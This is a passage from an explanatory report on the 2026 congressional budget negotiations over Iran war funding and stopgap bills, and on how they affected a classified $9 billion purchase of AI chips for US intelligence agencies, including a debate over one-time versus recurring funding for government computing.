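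Patty Murray of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, objected to paying for a war that Congress had not authorized. Chris Coons of Delaware, the senior Democrat on its defense subcommittee, said the administration was splitting its requests between supplementals, stopgaps and "a doomed reconciliation push", a complaint that could also apply to a chip purchase. He also wanted clear plans for the tens of billions of dollars that Congress had already provided for military investment and the Pentagon had not fully spent.

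A spending plan for the $9 billion in chips would have to be classified, so the administration could satisfy Coons and his colleagues on his second point only in private. House appropriators held a closed hearing on the supplemental on July 1, and several reportedly asked for more detail. They could have discussed the classified line there, but what they learned is not public.

Senators questioned Hegseth on July 21 in a public hearing that AP described as contentious. He told them the Pentagon was running short of money, even though Congress had given it about $150 billion through reconciliation the year before, according to AP's *House Republicans pass $95 billion Iran war budget package* (2026). Defense Daily reported that senators pressed him about items beyond the war. A purchase of AI chips would be such an item, but their questions do not show that they knew of the chip request.

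### The House votes of July 22

The next day the House passed its 2027 defense appropriations bill and, separately, a budget blueprint for the war. The appropriations bill would provide more than $1 trillion for the Pentagon, according to McDaniel (2026) in *House passes Pentagon funding bill and a blueprint to unlock new dollars*.

The vote on the blueprint was 216 to 214, with every Democrat opposed. Some conservatives disliked it because it had no spending cuts to offset the cost. Kevin Kiley of California, a Republican turned independent, also voted no and said any measure funding a war should have support from both parties.

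The blueprint allowed for $95 billion, according to the AP: $60 billion for the Pentagon, $13 billion for other national security programs, $12 billion for farmers hurt by tariffs, and $10 billion for changes to voting law.

The Pentagon's share was $7.1 billion less than the White House had requested in the supplemental. The blueprint could not determine which programs would get less, because a budget resolution only gives committees sums, and they write the provisions later. The $60 billion and the $13 billion were each large enough to include the chips, but the figures don't show whether either did.

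Jodey Arrington of Texas, the Republican chairman of the House Budget Committee, described the package as "just bullets and bombs to finish the job". Taken literally, that would rule out AI chips, but also the money for farmers and voting changes, so he was probably trying to promote the package rather than describe it exactly.

Adopting a blueprint is the first step in reconciliation. The Senate would have had to adopt the same one, and both chambers would then have had to pass a bill based on it. Senate Republicans were already skeptical. On June 9, two weeks before the White House sent the supplemental, Mitch McConnell of Kentucky, who chairs the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, said it was "safe to conclude" that there would be no further reconciliation bill. Susan Collins of Maine, who chairs the full committee, agreed, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY27 Appropriations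 More Delays Expected*.

Their doubts also affected the Pentagon's separate plan for $46.0 billion in government AI infrastructure, which needed a reconciliation bill. If the intelligence agencies' chips were a secret part of that plan, their funding depended on a bill that two of the Senate's most important appropriators did not expect to see.

### Why the supplemental stalled before the midterms

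The supplemental had two possible routes through the Senate, and neither had enough votes. An ordinary bill needed 60 votes to end debate. Republicans held 53 seats, according to Banner and Backbone's *Nine Senate Democrats Move to Defund the Iran War by Dec. 11* (2026), so they needed at least seven votes from outside their party. Reconciliation required only a simple majority, but some Republicans whose votes or cooperation it needed did not want to use it.

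The approaching election made a compromise harder. The AP reported in July that most Americans disapproved of Trump's Iran strategy, and Democrats had little reason to help pay for it before the election. House Democrats argued that Congress should spend the money on lowering costs at home. Republicans could not easily drop the war money because their own administration was asking for it. Congress instead passed a short stopgap and postponed negotiations on a larger deal until after the midterms. Kalra (2026) reported in *Congress Punts Government Funding Fight Until After the Midterms* that the election results would probably shape any broader budget package.

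The fight over the war money could have held up the chips even if no one in Congress objected to them. Members vote on a package as a whole, so a senator who voted no to stop the war money would also have voted against everything else in the bill. The leaders could have passed the uncontroversial parts separately, but someone would have had to ask for that. Supporters of a secret program can make their case only to colleagues with access to the annex, so they can't hold press conferences, publish letters or recruit companies and state officials as they could for a public program.

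Farm aid, a public item, remained under discussion after its original bill stalled. The White House included it in the June supplemental, House Republicans put $12 billion for farmers in their July blueprint, and negotiators were discussing emergency farm aid again in December as part of a stopgap. The chip money could have moved between bills in the same way without any public record, or it could have been left behind in the supplemental.

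Sharing a budget line with war costs would have further disadvantaged the chip money. The classified line was made public only as a single total, and CSIS analysts thought only a small part of it was for the war. Democrats without access to the details could not tell which part they were opposing. A lawmaker looking for savings could have cut several billion dollars from the line without saying, or perhaps knowing, what the cut would stop.

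### The September stopgap

The House passed its first version of the stopgap on July 21, the day of Hegseth's hearing. It would have run until December 4, according to CBS News' *House passes short-term bill to punt government funding fight past midterm elections* (2026). The Senate passed a stopgap in early August. On September 1 the House easily passed the final bill, which kept agencies open through December 11, as Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026) reported. Trump signed it the next day.

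A stopgap keeps most funding at existing levels and excludes money for new programs, unless Congress writes in an exception, which budget officials call an "anomaly". If Congress had not funded the chip purchase in fiscal 2026, the stopgap had no existing level to continue.

Suppose Congress had provided $500 million for classified cloud computing in 2026. Under a stopgap, the agencies could keep spending at roughly that yearly rate, or about $99 million for the 72 days from October 1 to December 11. They could renew contracts and keep their current systems running, but they could not expand the program to $9.5 billion.

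Some purchases fall between the two. If an agency rented more capacity on a cloud service it already used, its lawyers might reasonably argue that it was continuing an existing program. That argument would be much harder to make for a new data center. Even for the cloud service, the extra rent would have to come out of money available at the old rate, so some other activity would get less.

The $800 million was less exposed to this problem because Congress had already provided it. The agencies could have kept signing contracts with it during the stopgap, unless officials had put it in a one-year operations account that expired on September 30.

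The administration knew that new programs needed exceptions to start under the stopgap. *OMB Pushes for CR Exceptions to Begin Navy Trump-Class Battleship Program* (Smith, 2026) reports that in July the Office of Management and Budget asked Congress for one so the Navy could start work on a new class of battleship. The administration could have asked for a similar exception for AI chips. Nothing public indicates that it did, though it might have made a classified request.

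### The Senate's draft defense bill

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the Senate's version of the 2027 defense bill on November 16, about seven weeks into the fiscal year it was supposed to fund and after Republicans had lost the midterm elections. The text, released with four other spending bills, was a draft prepared for a committee vote. By November 30 the Senate had passed none of the 12 annual spending bills and the House had passed three, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*.

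The draft would provide nearly $1.1 trillion for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The administration had wanted to get nearly $69 billion of this through reconciliation, according to *Defense, 2027*, a summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republican majority. McConnell and his colleagues moved that money into the regular bill, partly because they distrusted one-time funding.

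The draft could have funded the AI infrastructure plan, but it probably did not cover all of it. According to the summary, $9.4 billion of the nearly $69 billion is for Golden Dome, the planned missile defense system, and $5.7 billion is for F-35 fighters, which leaves about $54 billion. The draft also includes $40.6 billion for new multiyear munitions contracts, and the summary describes moving such contracts into the regular bill. If more than about $8 billion of the munitions money came from the reconciliation request, the remainder could not cover the full $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure, though it could still cover a smaller AI purchase.

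The published descriptions of the Senate panel's draft do not point to a large public line for AI computing. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reviews the draft's technology spending, including drones, missile defense software and satellites. The only money for AI infrastructure it mentions is the $46 billion in the administration's reconciliation request. MeriTalk's readers sell technology to the government, so it would probably have reported a large public line for AI computing if there had been one. The descriptions cannot rule out a secret line, which the committee would have put in the classified annex.

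The draft shows that appropriators were willing to adopt items from the stalled packages. It includes an additional $3.3 billion for the Space Force's data network and $2 billion for tracking aircraft from space. The June supplemental request included $4 billion for the same two efforts. The committee may also have funded the chip purchase in the annex, which senators with access could check.

Negotiators might still cut whatever was in the draft. Coons expected the final defense total to be closer to $1 trillion, according to a summary in Defense Daily's *White House Seeks Exemptions In Next CR For Munitions Boosts*. Reaching that total would mean cutting about $70 billion from the House bill, or slightly more from the Senate draft. A large purchase that had not started would be easier to cut than soldiers' pay or a submarine under construction, although the agencies' supporters could argue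 that the chip shortage made the purchase urgent.

### The exceptions requested in November

By late November Congress needed another stopgap. Mike Rounds of South Dakota, a Republican on the Senate Appropriations Committee, said he was not hearing anyone talk about finishing the annual bills (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). He expected a stopgap lasting until February or March, possibly with some exceptions.

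On November 23, the White House sent Congress a 12-page list of the exceptions it wanted. The list covered 22 Pentagon programs (Rosenberg, 2026, *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding*). The largest requests included more than $21 billion for two submarine programs and $5 billion for Golden Dome. The administration also asked again for authority to buy the new battleship. It warned that the Army and Navy could owe up to $4.4 billion in cancellation charges if they did not fund Tomahawk missile production by June 2027.

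The notable requests that Rosenberg described did not include AI chips for the intelligence agencies. This is better evidence than the lack of any mention in the defense bills, because a stopgap would not normally fund the purchase without an exception, and the White House had good reason to ask for one if it still wanted the chips quickly. It is still not strong evidence, because the White House had kept the $9 billion request secret since May and was unlikely to include it in a list it was sending around Congress, which Politico obtained and published. The list also described more Pentagon exceptions as "forthcoming".

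The warning about Tomahawks shows that the White House thought lawmakers were more likely to be persuaded to grant an exception if it named a deadline and the consequences of missing it. The intelligence agencies could perhaps have made a similar argument if a supplier was holding chips or data center space for them, but the Times did not report any such deadline.

### The talks before December 11

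In early December, negotiators were trying to combine the next stopgap with part of the supplemental. Democrats offered to support some of the defense money in return for limits on the war. Tammy Duckworth of Illinois, Tim Kaine of Virginia and Jeff Merkley of Oregon proposed banning funding for offensive operations against Iran unless Congress authorized them.

Their proposal would not have stopped a purchase of AI chips, because it exempted intelligence activities, along with defensive operations, support to allies and evacuating Americans. WSOC-TV's *Democrats see new leverage to restrict Trump's war in Iran*, an AP report, lists the intelligence exception without further explanation. The agencies would still have needed an appropriation, because the exception provided no money.

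That depended on how much of the supplemental the deal would include. Kaine said it was a matter of how many of the Democrats' restrictions Republicans could accept and "how much of the supplemental request could the Ds accept". Almost everyone who publicly described the defense money talked about munitions. Collins was exploring wording that would fund replacement weapons but not further offensive operations. John Cornyn, an outgoing Republican from Texas, was willing to temporarily leave out additional money for the war to get weapons restocked.

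If the final deal covered only munitions, the classified line would get nothing. But negotiators could include classified money and still describe the package as munitions funding. Jewish Insider's account of the Democratic offer mentions munitions "and other military supplies", which does not obviously include the CIA's computers. If the final text deemed additional intelligence money authorized, as Hegseth had requested in July, that would suggest that some of the supplemental's intelligence money was still in the deal.

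The parties also differed over how long the stopgap should last. Cole wanted a package that ran to the end of the fiscal year on September 30 and would not agree to restrictions that Trump opposed, according to Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits*. The White House had suggested March 31. *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War* (Rainey, 2026) reported that Rosa DeLauro of Connecticut, who was expected to lead the House Appropriations Committee in the next Congress, preferred mid-March and doubted that a shutdown would end the war. Murray wanted all the annual bills to wait until early 2027, when Democrats would have the most influence over them, according to the law firm Steptoe's newsletter, *The Topline* (2026).

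A stopgap lasting until March 31 would cover half the fiscal year. Without an exception or money from the supplemental, the chip purchase could not go ahead until more than ten months after the Times reported that the White House had approved it. By then, Democrats would control both chambers. The House-passed defense bill and the Senate draft would have expired with the old Congress in early January, so the new majority would have to write its own bill and decide again what to put in the annex. Its appropriators would include Coons, who had already asked for better spending plans.

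By December 5 there was still no final agreement. John Kennedy of Louisiana, a Republican appropriator, said the two parties in the Senate effectively had a deal and were waiting for the White House, according to Jewish Insider's *Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems* (2026). He described the talks as "90% there", but the amount of supplemental defense money was among the unresolved issues. He also said Democrats had given up on cutting off money for the naval blockade of Iran. The AP, however, reported that the blockade remained a sticking point, and Duckworth and Kaine still considered it an offensive operation.

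Senate Majority Leader John Thune of South Dakota hoped to finish the deal over the weekend. Both chambers would then have to pass it, and Trump would have to sign it, before funding ran out at the end of December 11. Even Democrats who supported the restrictions doubted that Congress could fully control what happened to the money afterward. Peter Welch of Vermont said the President had "an immense amount of latitude" to move money, whatever lawmakers did.

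## The dispute over one-time money and a lasting supply of computing

If Congress provided the $9 billion, the agencies could buy one round of chips, but they would need newer ones within a few years, and the Times did not report how they would pay for those. The Pentagon, the Senate's appropriators and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, all took positions relevant to this problem, and each had something to gain. OpenAI was responding to the report about the $9 billion, but the others were mostly arguing about defense spending in general, so applying their arguments to AI chips requires some inference.

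The appropriators used "one-time money" to mean supplemental appropriations and reconciliation bills, which provide a sum once. An annual appropriation also runs out, but the next year's budget usually starts from it, and a stopgap funding bill normally continues it.

### OpenAI's proposal for "strategic compute"

On May 26, four days after the Times story, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate. He cited the story and urged them to look beyond "a one time funding request". He wanted what he called strategic compute, meaning a ready supply of chips, data centers, energy infrastructure and technical staff that the government could use to run the most advanced models.

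Lehane's main argument was that AI models improve within months, but the government takes much longer to install the equipment to run them. An agency that starts buying equipment when a model appears may still be preparing to run it when the next one arrives. He was especially concerned about cyber defense, because the newest models had become much more capable of both threatening and protecting critical infrastructure.

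Lehane gave one example of the approach working. The Department of Energy already had the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, so researchers there could run OpenAI's o3 model for national security work when it became available. He called this an exception and said the government had underinvested in similar capacity.

The example shows that having a suitable machine already installed helps, but not that the same machine will suit later models. Lehane called o3 a frontier model of its time but did not say whether Venado could run OpenAI's newest models. In May the intelligence agencies had chips, but not the kind the newest versions of ChatGPT required. A strategic supply bought a few years earlier and never updated could have left them in the same position.

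OpenAI sells models that would run on such a supply, so it would benefit from the purchase, possibly more than its competitors. Anthropic's model still ran on the NSA's older chips, so in that case keeping the government's hardware up to date would have helped OpenAI most.

OpenAI had asked for government support before. In a 2025 letter to the White House, Lehane proposed a strategic reserve of the raw materials for AI systems and argued that direct funding could shorten the wait for transformers and other grid equipment, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Soon afterward, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could backstop the financing of AI data centers, but later walked back the remark. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in *Letter to OpenAI from Senator Warren* that she was concerned the company was laying the groundwork for government guarantees.

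The May 2026 letter contained no request for a guarantee and no specific sum. Lehane left it to Congress and the administration to decide how to pay.

### Comparing chips with oil

Lehane compared strategic compute to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of crude oil, though he acknowledged "distinctions" between them. The comparison works best for the danger of a shortage. Sanders, Egan and Madigan write in *American AI companies can't get enough chips* that AI chip production had become a binding constraint on new computing capacity in 2026, and that additional factories take years to build. In an emergency, a government that already had chips would not have to compete for new ones.

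The comparison fails because computing can't be stored like crude oil. Oil remains useful after decades underground, but chips become outdated in storage, and an agency can't recover the hours a chip sits idle.

A stockpile of unused chips would be especially wasteful during a shortage. Sanders and colleagues argued that scarcity gives the United States more reason to put every chip to its highest-value use. They were writing mainly about exports and researchers' access, but their argument also applies to a government reserve.

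A sensible reserve would therefore have to be a working system with spare capacity. The agencies could use it every day, for example to sort intercepted communications, and postpone less urgent work when they needed to test a new model or respond to a crisis. The power grid is a closer comparison than oil because a grid needs maintenance and new equipment every year. Lehane conceded part of this when he wrote that the government's compute should be "refreshable". National Compute, a company building a shared computing network, also compares its network to the power grid, according to Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, a Romanian article based on Politico's reporting.

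How soon the agencies would need to replace the chips depends on what they want the chips to do. Nvidia releases a new chip every year, but older ones can still do useful work, as the NSA's use of the Anthropic model shows. An agency that always wanted to run the newest models would have to replace its chips much sooner than one that mainly needed to keep existing tools running.

Suppose the agencies spent $6 billion of the $9 billion on chips and servers and the rest on buildings. Replacing that hardware every four years at the same price would cost an average of $1.5 billion a year, or about 2 percent of what Congress gave the National Intelligence Program in fiscal 2026. Replacing it every two years would cost $3 billion a year, or nearly 4 percent.

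That money would probably have to come from the regular budget. Defense One (2026) reported that the White House expected regular defense budgets to rise from $1.15 trillion to $1.36 trillion over the next decade, less than 2 percent a year. The White House had not published plans for any reconciliation money after 2027.

### Fast money, slow contracts

In his July statement to Senate appropriators, published by the Department of War, Hegseth argued that adversaries do not follow the Pentagon's budget cycle, in which officials plan requests years before they spend the money. He said the supplemental was necessary because the department had to be more flexible in the near term.

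Jules Hurst, then the acting comptroller, had made a similar case for reconciliation. According to MeriTalk, he said the Pentagon had put critical priorities in that package to get more flexibility in how and when it used the money. Both men were seeking more money for their own department and more freedom in spending it.

They were defending large packages that covered everything from munitions to satellites, although Hegseth listed computing and AI among the investments he considered urgent. Their argument is stronger for chips than for most military equipment. The Navy can predict fairly well how many submarines it will need in three years, but the recent demand for AI computing surprised many experts. An official planning for it years ahead would probably have asked for too little money or the wrong equipment.

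The appropriators answered that quick approval by Congress had not led to quick spending. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* cited the Pentagon's reconciliation money from 2025. Almost a year after Congress approved it, officials had obligated only 50 percent, a slower pace than for regular appropriations. The committee did not rule out supplementals and reconciliation, but wanted them to "complement" adequate annual funding.

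The 50 percent figure covers defense programs of every kind, and the committee did not give a separate figure for computing. Some of the delay may have been reasonable, since complicated contracts take time. But a similar delay would be a problem for chips, because if an agency took a year to sign a contract, Nvidia would probably have a newer chip by then.

The appropriators also had a stake in protecting their own power, because reconciliation lets other committees decide how to spend the money. But they had a practical objection too. Mitch McConnell said his subcommittee had spent months helping the armed services with shortfalls, which he blamed on Washington's habit of treating "one-time infusions of cash" as a substitute for annual funding, according to Roll Call's *Members split on plan to use reconciliation again to boost defense* (2026).

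Money sought through reconciliation also depended on a bill that might never pass. In June Susan Collins told the Air Force secretary that the administration was taking "a terrible risk", according to Colorado Politics' *Senate GOP cool to House push for third party-line budget bill* (2026). In November John Thune said it was an "open question" whether Republicans had the votes for the Pentagon's $350 billion package, as CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"* reported. Chris Coons told Defense Daily's *No Path To Defense Reconciliation, Including GOP’s $350 Billion, Coons Says* that there had never been a path for it. The same doubts applied to the House's July blueprint, which included $13 billion for other national security programs. That $13 billion was intelligence money, according to Defense Daily's *House Republicans’ Blueprint For Reconciliation 3.0 Includes $60 Billion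 For Defense*.

The Pentagon's AI infrastructure plan was particularly exposed. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* reported that a $4.2 billion purchasing line for the plan depended entirely on reconciliation. The line had received no money in fiscal 2025 or 2026, so a stopgap that extended earlier funding levels would not help either.

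House appropriators raised a further problem with the administration splitting one program between two bills, using the F-35 fighter as their example. The White House's budget office had paid for some parts, including radars, entirely from one side of the budget or the other, and had credited all the expected savings from a long-term contract to the regular request. As a result, the regular request would pay for only six jets, not the 32 it listed, according to The Cipher Brief's *Congress Questions Pentagon Spending*.

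The same mistake could be worse with a data center. If Congress paid for the building in the annual bill, but the reconciliation bill that included money for the chips failed, the agencies would have an empty building. If Congress paid only for the chips, the chips would lose value while the agencies looked for somewhere to install them.

### Buying or renting

The Pentagon preferred to own its equipment. Its $29.5 billion "AI Arsenal" request covered secure data centers at several sites and, at the same time, an "initial fleet" of AI chips and supercomputers to put in them, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. An official told the outlet that government-owned infrastructure would make the most of federal buying power.

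One-time money suits the buildings best, because the government pays for construction once and a data center with enough power and cooling can hold several generations of chips. One-time money can also buy the first set of chips, but it is a poor way to pay for replacements, and the phrase "initial fleet" suggests that officials expected to need them. House appropriators argued that recurring purchases belong in annual bills, MeriTalk reported. They were discussing military procurement generally, but chips that the agencies replace every few years are also recurring purchases.

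The agencies would also have to decide when to order the chips. Two private data centers planned on Army land give a rough idea of construction times, since their developers had about one to three years to build them. The Army selected the developers in March 2026, according to Mother Jones' *Trump’s Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (2026). The investment firm Carlyle is due to finish its center at Fort Bliss in Texas by 2027, and CyrusOne is due to finish its center at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah by 2029, according to XYZ's *Pentagon chce centrów danych dla AI. Kongres chce kontroli*, a Polish article.

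These are commercial sites, and a data center for secret work could take longer. Over three years, Nvidia would normally release about three new chips. An agency could start construction immediately and choose its chips shortly before the building was ready. But during a shortage it might have to reserve them earlier, before it knew which models it would run.

If an agency rents capacity from a cloud company, the company owns the hardware and has to replace it. The agency avoids being stuck with old chips, but it has to keep paying for as long as it uses the service. Spread over five years, $9 billion would pay for $1.8 billion of rented computing a year. In the sixth year the agencies would need another $1.8 billion from the regular budget or lose the service. If they had bought the chips, they would still have them, though the chips would be old and the agencies would still have to pay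 for electricity and staff. Annual appropriations therefore suit renting better than one-time money does.

However, large providers often prefer long-term contracts with the biggest AI labs, according to Antena 3. In a tight market, a customer that can promise only one year of payments may therefore have to wait or pay more. One possible solution is for Congress to fund several years of computing in advance through prepaid credits. National Compute planned to donate $100 million in computing credits to the administration, though these were for scientific research, not secret intelligence work.

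A long rental contract would carry some of the same risk as owning the chips. The Senate appropriators warned that multiyear contracts without enough regular funding tie up a growing share of the budget and make it harder to respond to new needs. They were writing about weapons, but an agency with a five-year rental at a fixed price would have the same problem if newer chips made computing cheaper.

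Secrecy also makes renting less flexible. A cloud company can quickly rent an idle commercial server to someone else, but only a few customers can use a server on a classified network. The company would therefore probably want payment for the classified server whether or not the agencies used it.

The agencies may therefore do best to own enough capacity for steady work, such as searching intercepted communications, and rent more when they need to test new models. The public record does not show whether the $9 billion request was based on this approach.

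The developers on Army land offer a third option, in which private investors pay for construction. The Army has promised that the projects will need no up-front public money. Mother Jones reported that the Army also opposed a House proposal to ban Chinese-built components from data centers on bases, warning that the ban could drive away more than $1.3 billion in private capital. Even if the agencies could eventually use such sites for secret work, they would still need annual funding to pay the owners.

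### Coons's demand for spending plans

Coons wanted the Pentagon to explain how it was using the money it already had. In February, when Republicans proposed another $450 billion for defense through reconciliation, he said the administration should first account for the $150 billion from 2025, according to Roll Call. Coons (2026) again demanded spending plans in his June statement on the supplemental.

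Coons, a Democrat who opposed the war with Iran, had a political reason to make it harder for the administration to get money, but the Pentagon's record supported his complaint. Betty McCollum of Minnesota, the senior Democrat on the House defense appropriations subcommittee, said the department had taken ten months to explain how it would spend the 2025 money. In October 2025 the department sent Congress a plan for the first $90 billion but classified the whole document, and Democrats on the Senate Budget Committee objected.

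The case for classifying a plan is stronger when the purchase itself is secret. Lawmakers could still ask when each building would be ready, which chips it would hold and how the agencies would pay to replace them. The administration would find it hard to dismiss the last question, since Hegseth told senators that long-term dominance could not depend on "piecemeal supplementals".

Hegseth's supporters could reply that waiting for a plan would defeat the purpose of providing money quickly. Ten months is most of the time between Nvidia chip generations. Congress could reduce the delay by releasing the construction money first and the chip money once it had a satisfactory plan, because the agencies could not install the chips until the buildings were ready. Coons did not propose this for chips, and his requests for plans concerned military investment in general.
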